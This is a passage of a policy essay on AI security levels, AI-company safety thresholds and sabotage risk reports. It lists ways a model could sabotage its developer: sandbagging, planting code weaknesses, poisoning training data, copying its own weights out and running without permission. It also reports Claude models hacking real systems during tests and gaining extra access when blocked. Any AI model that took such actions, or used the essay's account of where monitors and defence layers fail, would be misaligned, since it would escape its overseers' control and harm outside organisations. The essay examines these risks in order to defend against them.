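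NRC officials replied that the staff had made the changes after further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. The NRC had consulted the industry while still assessing the threat because it wanted to act quickly after the attacks, and it had since gone back to doing the two steps one after the other. The staff also kept some parts of the threat description that the industry disliked, including the violent insider.

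The reply explains the haste better than the results. GAO noted that the staff had made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence hadn't changed. The NRC's commissioners then removed two more weapons against their own staff's advice. Police had found one of these weapons in caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason in their joint decision and differing reasons in their individual notes. The Department of Energy, which guards comparable sites, included weapons that the NRC left out.

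The commissioners were entitled to ask what a private guard force can reasonably do, but one figure had to serve as both an estimate of the attacker's strength and a limit on the owner's duty. If the NRC had recorded the two separately, the difference would have shown how much of the defence the government needed to provide. GAO asked for explicit criteria, but NRC officials thought that detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners' discretion.

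### RAND's routes, attackers and levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) applied similar reasoning to AI. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 routes, in nine groups, by which someone might steal a model's weights. These include guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. The researchers included a route if they found that someone had used it against a real system, or if enough experts vouched for it.

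A company can use such a list to see where to look for weaknesses, but the list alone isn't enough to decide how much protection it needs. RAND therefore added five classes of attacker, each able to do everything the classes below it can, and matched each class to a security level. Each level also includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Class | Attackers | Level | Some of the measures added |
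|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | SL1 | Standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | SL3 | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
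| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Experts scored each route from 1 to 5 on how feasible it was for each class of attacker. As a rule, a defence against a route belongs in the lowest level where the route scores above 1 for the matching class, though the researchers adjusted the results after further discussion.

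For example, some attacks pick up signals that leak from computing equipment, and RAND first calls for protection against the simplest of these at SL4. A company that expects nothing worse than criminals can stop at SL3 and save the money. If it decides that a leading intelligence agency might target it as part of routine operations, its attacker moves into the fourth class, and it needs this protection along with everything else in SL1 to SL4. It doesn't have to guess which agency will attack or whether that agency will try this route. RAND found eight routes that are probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for the fourth or fifth.

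This approach combines a list of threats with a scale of capability, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. With only a scale, a company might spend its whole security budget on software and leave a copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine. RAND stresses that strong defences against one kind of attack don't compensate for a gap elsewhere.

The scores apply to a single operation, so a company must also consider how many operations it will face. Suppose a defence stops 95 per cent of operations by the fourth class. If twenty independent operations target it in a year, the chance that it stops them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. RAND estimates that the leading states can mount more than 100 standard operations a year across all their targets.

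RAND also assumes that there are routes its experts don't know about, which is the main reason for the independent layers. If each layer fails against a certain attacker one time in ten, and the failures are unrelated, two layers fail together one time in 100 and four one time in 10,000. The layers can therefore stop an attack by a route nobody predicted, as long as that route doesn't defeat all of them.

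The estimates are least certain for the strongest attackers, where the stakes are highest. Experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers and the first two security levels. But some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the fifth and strongest class of attacker. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

### Security levels in 2026

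RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since extended the method to the ideas behind AI models, such as better ways to train them. It lists 44 routes of attack and uses the same five classes of attacker. Ideas are harder to guard than weights because someone can give one away in a short conversation. RAND thought most leading developers might already have the measures for its lower security levels.

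No company is known to have reached SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is a first draft, published in March, of what SL5 would require. They want companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. They describe the fifth class of attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on the things that take longest to arrange, such as specially built facilities and chips with new security features.

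Companies have mostly aimed lower. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, which predates the current policies, found that Google DeepMind planned for SL4 at most, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research. Only Anthropic wanted to protect its models against states, and it didn't seem on track to do so in time. OpenAI intended to write a higher standard later, and xAI had not described any future security. Google published a new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that such frameworks "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

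Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, refers to RAND's scale directly. It makes recommendations for the whole industry at four thresholds:

- For AI that helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft and doesn't mention a RAND level.
- For AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".
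- For AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research, it again recommends roughly SL4.
- For AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, it gives no RAND level and asks for a strong argument that they won't.

Anthropic keeps these recommendations separate from its own plans and says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. For automated research, it promises ambitious projects to develop better security against the best-resourced attackers, which is a weaker commitment than promising to reach a given level of security.

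The recommendation of SL4 for automated research also looks a level too low. Anthropic wants developers to show that even users backed by "top-tier states" couldn't do much more harm by stealing the weights. But RAND designed SL4 for the standard operations of such states, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. Thiergart and colleagues give a company close to automating AI research as a primary use for SL5.

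Testing is another problem. A nuclear plant can hire people to play its attackers, but Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Priorities* that no commercial red team can fully imitate the fifth class. They suggest giving testers insider passwords, knowledge of the system and simulated access through unknown software flaws. Some of them work for a company that sells red-teaming, as they disclose, but the gap follows from RAND's definition, because a team that matched the most capable states at their best would need resources that few businesses have.

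### When the attacker is already inside

RAND's five classes describe people and organisations, and a company's own AI system could fit more than one of them. The system's position as an insider suggests the third class, but its skill at finding software flaws might put it in the fifth or above. Yet without human help it can't plug in a device or follow someone through a locked door, as any amateur could.

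RAND's scale assumes that a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can, but AI's abilities are too uneven for that to hold. Chess ratings have the same problem with the Go program that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs. A company could instead keep RAND's list of routes and score its AI on each one separately. Gekker and colleagues propose a similar catalogue, which would distinguish what AI agents can do from what people can.

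Even the fifth class doesn't set a safe upper limit. An AI company may be able to run more than 1,000 copies of a model at once on computers it has already paid for. The copies would lack a state's spies and the access it has built up over decades, but they could work without rest and coordinate with each other. Nobody would know how to score a sixth class for superhuman agents. RAND's experts relied largely on attacks that had already happened, and they couldn't score a route that none of them had thought of.

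Many of the higher-level measures also protect a boundary with the outside world, and the AI system is inside that boundary. This is clearest at SL5, which Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to need when AI is doing much of the research. The isolated network that keeps foreign agencies out would then be full of AI agents at work. They call misaligned AI "a distinct form of insider threat" and say that defences against states will help with it to a large extent, but their draft contains no measures specific to it.

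Gekker and colleagues explain why existing defences against insiders don't suit AI agents well. Security systems usually assume either many users with little access or a few trusted people with a lot. AI agents can have the broad access of trusted people while far outnumbering ordinary users, which could overwhelm checks that depend on human attention.

Vetting is one such check. In 2003 the NRC allowed plants to use background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations to lower the assumed likelihood of a violent insider. An AI system has no employment history to check. The nearest equivalent is to test its behaviour, but models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The nuclear precedent isn't very reassuring either, because the insiders in the mock attacks GAO watched only passed on information.

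Another common check requires a second person to approve sensitive actions. This works because two people usually know different things and make different mistakes. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI agents trained on similar data may share blind spots, so a second agent adds less protection than a second person. But people who have to approve very many requests get tired and start approving them with little scrutiny.

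Shared weaknesses also undermine RAND's layers. If there is a one-in-500 chance that a single flaw defeats all of them, eight layers can't bring the risk below one in 500, however small the product of their separate failure rates. Such a flaw is more likely if the same AI system helps to write, maintain or monitor several layers.

Anthropic recognises part of this in its policy. It plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, a term it explicitly extends to AI systems. It accepts that the argument for safety may at first rest mainly on a model's lack of ability, and that this argument will stop working as models improve. It also warns that AI systems may by then produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and could have manipulated it.

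The most dependable limits don't require an estimate of the attacker's strength. RAND and Thiergart and colleagues both propose hardware that restricts how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. If the weights take up two terabytes and only ten gigabytes can leave each day, copying them out takes at least 200 days, whoever the attacker is. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would do little except obstruct legitimate work.

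Gekker and colleagues would also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property, such as never sending out more than a set amount of data. If its assumptions are true, the proof holds however capable the attacker is. They would add narrow, temporary permissions, so that each agent can reach only what its current task requires.

These limits are much better at preventing theft than sabotage. At ten gigabytes a day, sending out the weights would take 200 days, but sending a megabyte of harmful code would take about nine seconds. If the company has asked the agent to write code, the agent has permission to send it. A proof that the agent can't exceed its limit doesn't show that what it sends within that limit is safe.

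## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies mostly rank models by what they can do, unlike RAND's scale, which ranks the people who might steal a model. A company can use these thresholds without knowing who would misuse its model, just as the Pentagon in 2001 hoped to plan around weapons without knowing which country would use them.

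Anthropic first published its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The company gives reasons for most of the changes, so the revisions show what went wrong when it tried to specify in advance which abilities would be dangerous.

### The if-then design of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's policy sorted dangers and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of labs that handle dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model had ASL-3 abilities, the company had to put the listed ASL-3 safeguards in place. If it couldn't do so, it had to stop training or releasing more capable models until it could. Anthropic later described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

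The company retested a model whenever its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the danger point. With this margin, a model that only just avoided the warning could grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the danger point.

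These rules were specific enough for Anthropic to catch itself breaking them. In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without first amending the policy, which arguably required an amendment.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step.
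- In one domain, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, which it didn't know how to predict with confidence.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The missed deadline was the easiest to notice and mattered least. The third lapse was potentially worse because a test that finds nothing is weak evidence if the testers didn't try hard enough, as is also true of red teaming. Anthropic also found that the three-month deadline had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

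### From fixed tests to an argued case

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that predefined tests might miss emerging risks, or might give a warning well before a model was dangerous. Its best tests were also changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

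The new rule was stricter in one respect, because the company had to explain why the evidence as a whole showed that the model lacked the ability. Under the old rule, passing the listed tests was enough, even if they had missed something. But outsiders can check a test score more easily than they can judge whether an argument is good enough.

One of the original triggers, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there, had also turned out to be too low. Anthropic had named this ability before working out how it would lead to serious harm. It later decided that the ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards, and turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" that would lead to more tests.

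The company made its lists of safeguards less prescriptive in the same revision. It now specified the standard that ASL-3 protections had to meet but left the technical details open, much as Davis had left open the choice of weapons.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main danger for weapons was that many users would get past the model's restrictions, and that a few employees stealing the model's weights would hardly affect that danger. For automated research, it argued that the danger was sabotage by the AI system inside the company, which didn't require anyone to steal the weights.

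That is a sensible way to decide which protections matter, but the timing was awkward, because Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it had to meet it. It applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 at release because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold.

### The rewrite of 2026

By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether its models had crossed the threshold for AI that could do the work of its junior researchers. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

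Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company stopped listing the controls that future models would need because it had found such lists "overly rigid", and it kept the ASL labels only for protections already in use. For future models, it described the argument a developer should make and the people or systems the argument should cover. For instance, a developer whose AI can automate research should argue that malicious employees with the highest level of access couldn't use it to do much more catastrophic harm. Anthropic specified that internal controls should restrict the chief executive too.

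There is a good case for this change, because a fixed list can't anticipate every attack or new defence. The drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. Anthropic would like outside bodies to judge the arguments of every leading developer. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether its risk assessments are adequate.

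### What the current thresholds include

Version 3.4, still the current policy in November 2026, has four thresholds. The table lists the ability in each threshold separately from the other conditions.

| Threshold | What the AI can do | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with, say, a science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them | The weapons could cause catastrophic damage |
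| New chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people | A well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit one; the harm could match or exceed that of COVID-19 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Pursue goals on its own and deceive people, to a moderate degree | People rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets |
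| Automated research | Replace Anthropic's research staff, or dramatically speed up AI progress | A limit on cost for the first; AI as a plausible cause of the second |

Anthropic calls these "capability or usage" thresholds. A model could cross the third without becoming more capable, if the company gave it more access or relied on it more. This threshold is close to a full threat model because it specifies the AI's access as well as its abilities. The first two also specify who is using the model and how much damage the weapons could do.

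Anthropic has also reworded the second threshold. In February 2026 it applied to AI that could "significantly help" a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May it has applied to AI that can replace the specialist, but the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19. Because the new version requires more ability but less harm, it's hard to tell from the wording alone whether a model would now cross the threshold sooner or later.

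### Five attempts to define automated research

Anthropic has had the most trouble with the fourth threshold, which it added in 2024. It wanted the threshold to give early warning of AI that could improve AI so fast that every other danger would arrive before anyone was ready.

| Version | Main test |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: AI can fully automate entry-level research, or can dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute |
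| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in AI's overall abilities, and not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the company observes or expects a doubling of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

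Anthropic said the April change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but the two readings it separated differ greatly. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. To double its rate of progress, the company must make two years' progress in one, which means increasing effective compute 81-fold.

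If computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of improvement. Researchers can't achieve this just by thinking faster, because they also need computers for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, where research labour and computing for experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes about nine times as much labour. If AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by only about 21 per cent.

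A reader of version 3.0 could therefore have expected the threshold to be met when AI made researchers twice as productive, but Anthropic meant closer to nine times as productive. Cotra thinks the figure must now be higher, perhaps ten times, because good ideas get harder to find. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally estimate a twelvefold speed-up from the company's internal models.

The July revision also covered the case where AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose good ideas are running out, so effective compute would grow only threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it growing ninefold as before. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. That makes sense if the threshold is meant to warn of runaway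 progress, but it makes the threshold a poor warning of sabotage, because a company in that position would already depend on AI for half its progress. Anthropic has to rely on the third threshold to detect the risk of sabotage.

In August Anthropic reported that the acceleration it had observed was less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

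Any such measurement is far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from the threshold of two. The test also depends partly on what caused the speed-up. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the speed-up of 2025, though it thought AI had since become a key reason the faster pace continued. Outsiders can do little to check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

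On 10 November 2026, Anthropic filed an update saying that it had met the threshold, eight days after saying in its stock-market filing that it might "imminently" do so. Zinner reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The day before the update, it had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the second half of the test now concerns how fast a company is progressing, with its staff, computers and AI systems all contributing, rather than what a particular model can do.

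Anthropic's definition combines a result (faster progress), a cause (automation) and a forecast (further acceleration). Each addition answered a real objection but made it harder to tell when the threshold had been crossed. The Pentagon's 2004 definition of a capability had a similar fault, since it combined the objective, the tasks and the means.

Using forecasts does let a company respond to faster progress before it has proof. Published results reveal an acceleration only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for proof would respond late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had noticed a significant past acceleration only after it happened.

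Under the 2023 design, crossing a threshold led to a known list of safeguards. In November 2026 Anthropic said that it was still "evaluating the implications". The policy sets out some plans for this point, such as making Anthropic's own red team better at finding ways past the safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. It also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on models that have crossed the threshold. But it doesn't require training to stop if the plans fall behind.

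### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their triggers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both start from routes to harm, but they put different amounts of that reasoning into the trigger itself.

In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI tracks an area of ability only if it sees a plausible way for that ability to cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The area must also meet other tests, such as being measurable. OpenAI then sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and AI self-improvement. It uses routes to harm to choose which areas to track, but defines the thresholds mostly by what a model can do. For example, a model reaches "High" for self-improvement when it helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer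 would.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which Google revised in April 2026, the company identified the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and then the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. Several thresholds also include the harm itself. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, covers both an ability and a route to harm. A model crosses it by helping attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

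OpenAI's approach is easier to test, because an evaluator can compare a model with a mid-career engineer without estimating how many deaths the model might cause. But an impressive ability can be harmless, as Anthropic found with its first trigger for self-copying. Google DeepMind's wording avoids this problem, but an evaluator has to judge how attackers would use the model's help, so two evaluators who agree on what a model can do may disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

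All three companies also had to decide how to handle AI research, where a route to harm is hard to specify because the danger is how fast AI could advance. Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that can automate the work of any team improving AI at Google, and another for when people have used a model to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. As in Anthropic's policy, whether the second threshold is met depends partly on what is happening in the company and the industry.

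### Fixed promises or honest flexibility

Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced this promise with separate plans for the company and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that stopped while others carried on would leave the least careful to set the pace of development and would lose its own ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

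Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. They apply to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, those that have crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until it can do the same.

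Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is probably the most dangerous case. If two developers adopted these terms and neither could show that its models were safe, neither would have to stop. OpenAI had already made a similar exception in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

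*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement against the company that the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published on 18 November. More than 1,000 people signed the statement, including Nobel and Turing Award winners, and Hiscott and Hendrycks write that it highlighted the risks Anthropic was taking. One objection to the rewritten policy is that Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do. Another is that the company has left itself a great deal of latitude, since it writes the safety argument, decides whether the argument is strong, and describes the goals in its published safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

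Apart from competition, the main argument for the rewrite is honesty. Governments and other companies may rely on a promise to pause, so a promise that a company would abandon under pressure can do more harm than admitting it might not stop. Anthropic's record partly supports this argument, since the company had already narrowed or dropped several commitments when they came due. But the record also supports critics, who can reply that making fewer firm promises reduces the number of broken ones a company has to report.

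More than two years of misfiring tests and outdated lists are good evidence for asking developers to argue their case, but no evidence for dropping the promise to stop when the argument fails. The rewrite did both, though Anthropic could have kept the promise and left open how it would make the argument. The case for dropping it depends entirely on what rivals would do, and Anthropic makes that forecast itself while competing with them.

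Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed the release of its latest frontier model to develop stronger protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The delay is evidence that a flexible policy doesn't always lead to the least cautious choice. It also shows how much depends on the judgement of a few people, since nobody outside the company can say what would satisfy them.

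Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry needs to slow down. He proposes a law that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law binding every leading developer would remove Anthropic's main reason for giving up its unilateral promise, at least among the companies it covered. However, to enforce a speed limit, regulators would have to measure how fast AI is progressing and how much of that progress is due to AI, which Anthropic and METR found hard to determine even with access to Anthropic's private data.

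## A list of sabotage pathways and the incidents of 2026

Under the policy it rewrote in February 2026, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports to argue that its models are safe enough to use. The argument about sabotage by the models relies on a short list of risk pathways. This approach is closer to threat-based planning than a capability threshold is, because the adversary is a particular model with known access to a particular company, and the planners consider a few specific ways it could do harm.

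In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried out the format and judged the risk from that summer's models very low, though not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, is the clearest example of the method. Anthropic used this model heavily for its own work, sometimes with little human involvement, but released it to only a small group of customers.

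### Six routes to a later disaster

An AI model that writes much of an organisation's code or does much of its research could use that access to make a future disaster more likely. Anthropic lists six ways this could happen:

- doing worse work than it could across much of the company's safety research, which researchers call sandbagging
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
- hiding weaknesses in code that a later misaligned model could use
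- corrupting the training data of later models
- copying its own weights to outside computers and operating there by itself
- running inside the company's systems for a long time without permission

The first four pathways cause most of their harm through later models. For example, a model that sabotaged a test for deception this year might leave the company unable to spot a deceptive successor next year.

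Anthropic gives priority to conduct that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by about half, for example from 2 per cent to 3 per cent, rather than trying to cover every harm. It leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. It also leaves out routes that depend on outside customers, because so few of them had the model.

Anthropic changed these limits during the year. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) had also included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations and two more pathways: sabotaging research at other AI developers and sabotaging decisions in major governments. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) restored the two pathways but not the mistakes.

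| Report | Main models | Pathways | Honest mistakes | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | Included | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 | Excluded | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | 8 | Excluded | Low |

In April Anthropic called its six pathways "sufficiently representative" of the risks it meant to cover. It devoted about nine pages to them and about one to all other pathways. A representative list needn't be complete, but any pathway missing from it has to be similar enough to a listed one for the same evidence to apply. Similarly, RAND's researchers looked for a few test cases that would together stress every important factor in a war.

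### Would it try, and would it succeed?

To cause harm by any of these pathways, a model has to attempt it, and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic assesses the two separately and calls them the pillars of its estimate. The logic is a simple multiplication:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Anthropic doesn't put numbers on either pillar. If, for example, the chance of an attempt were 1 per cent and the chance of it succeeding were 10 per cent, the chance of harm would be 0.1 per cent.

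For the first pillar, Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview had harmful goals. It audited the model's behaviour, monitored its training and tested it internally. It also checked whether its training tasks might reward a model for seeking power, and found no tasks that scored highly on this measure. In earlier experiments, small changes to Anthropic's normal training hadn't readily produced models with subtle or consistent misalignment. But those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable, and Anthropic said this significantly limited its confidence.

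Anthropic also argued from experience. People had used its earlier models for huge numbers of tasks without seeing signs of a dangerous, consistent goal, and Anthropic didn't think those models were capable enough to hide one. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up from its predecessor than earlier models had been from theirs. It also acknowledged that a model might do nothing suspicious for months to avoid getting caught, in which case its good behaviour would prove little.

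The evidence for the second pillar is the design and coverage of the company's monitoring and security. But both pillars also draw on tests of how well the model can act covertly. If those tests underestimate that ability, both estimates are too low. If the true figures in the example above were 10 per cent for an attempt and 50 per cent for its success, the chance of harm would be 5 per cent, fifty times the first estimate.

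Anthropic reaches a conclusion on each pillar before applying it to the six pathways, so some of the argument would also hold for a pathway that isn't on the list. Suppose a model wanted to mislead Anthropic's managers about a rival's progress so that they would release the model's successor too early. Evidence that the model has no such ambitions, or that it's bad at keeping secrets, counts against this plan as much as against the six on the list.

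The second pillar depends more on the list, because safeguards protect particular things. Security around the weights can stop a model from copying itself out, and a code review may catch a hidden weakness, but neither would stop a misleading memo. An isolated environment limits any plan that requires escaping it, even one nobody thought of, but a model can write a misleading memo without escaping.

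Even the first pillar's generality extends only to harm from a model's own persistent goals. Anthropic had also seen its models do things they shouldn't to finish difficult tasks, such as gaining extra access when blocked. It considered this undesirable but didn't think it implied a significantly higher risk of serious harm.

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before using the model more widely as an agent inside the company, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. A 24-hour review is short for a model that can work on a single task for much longer than a day.

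### The August report

In August Anthropic expanded the argument into eight numbered claims. It divided the total risk from misalignment into risk through its eight pathways, risk through any other pathway, and risk from deliberately engineered misalignment. It then divided the first of these by the kind of misalignment. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each kind, the expected harm is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

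The table gives the main claims in Anthropic's report about the eight pathways.

| Kind of misalignment | How serious is it? | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Most of this depends on the first of the eight claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. If they did, the absence of warning signs would mean much less. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts this. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is the milder kind, because the context might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

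For routes that aren't on the list, Anthropic relies on its seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", which takes up about two pages. thezvi considers the eight pathways a reasonable list of things that could go wrong, but objects to treating an argument that those eight are handled as an argument that everything else is too. He compares this to machine learning, where researchers test a system on examples kept out of its training because success on familiar examples proves little. Anthropic had already thought about how to handle all eight pathways, so its readiness for them is a poor guide to its readiness for pathways not on the list.

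Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but chose the higher rating as a precaution because it had become less certain. thezvi would have said "medium", but he points out that nobody has strictly defined these terms, so it's hard to say how large the change is.

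Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe METR's outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during Anthropic's own tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth in transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned a broader set of roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else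 as serious.

The fourth case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic already had the evidence in its files when it rated the risk from that model "very low" in February, and when it argued from experience with earlier models in April. The case shows that the company could go months without noticing a serious incident, and thezvi adds that it only went looking because of events at OpenAI. The case doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had a hidden goal, which is what the argument from experience was mainly about.

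### The July test

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI models, describes something close to the unfamiliar example that thezvi wanted. In late July 2026, AISI staff were comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks for measuring how well an AI agent can hack. In each run, an agent had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. The staff did 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

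The staff had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. They had also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. Both choices were common practice, because the purpose was to measure the most a model could do. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation for defensive security work, comes without the filters built into the company's public models, which makes the second choice look less artificial.

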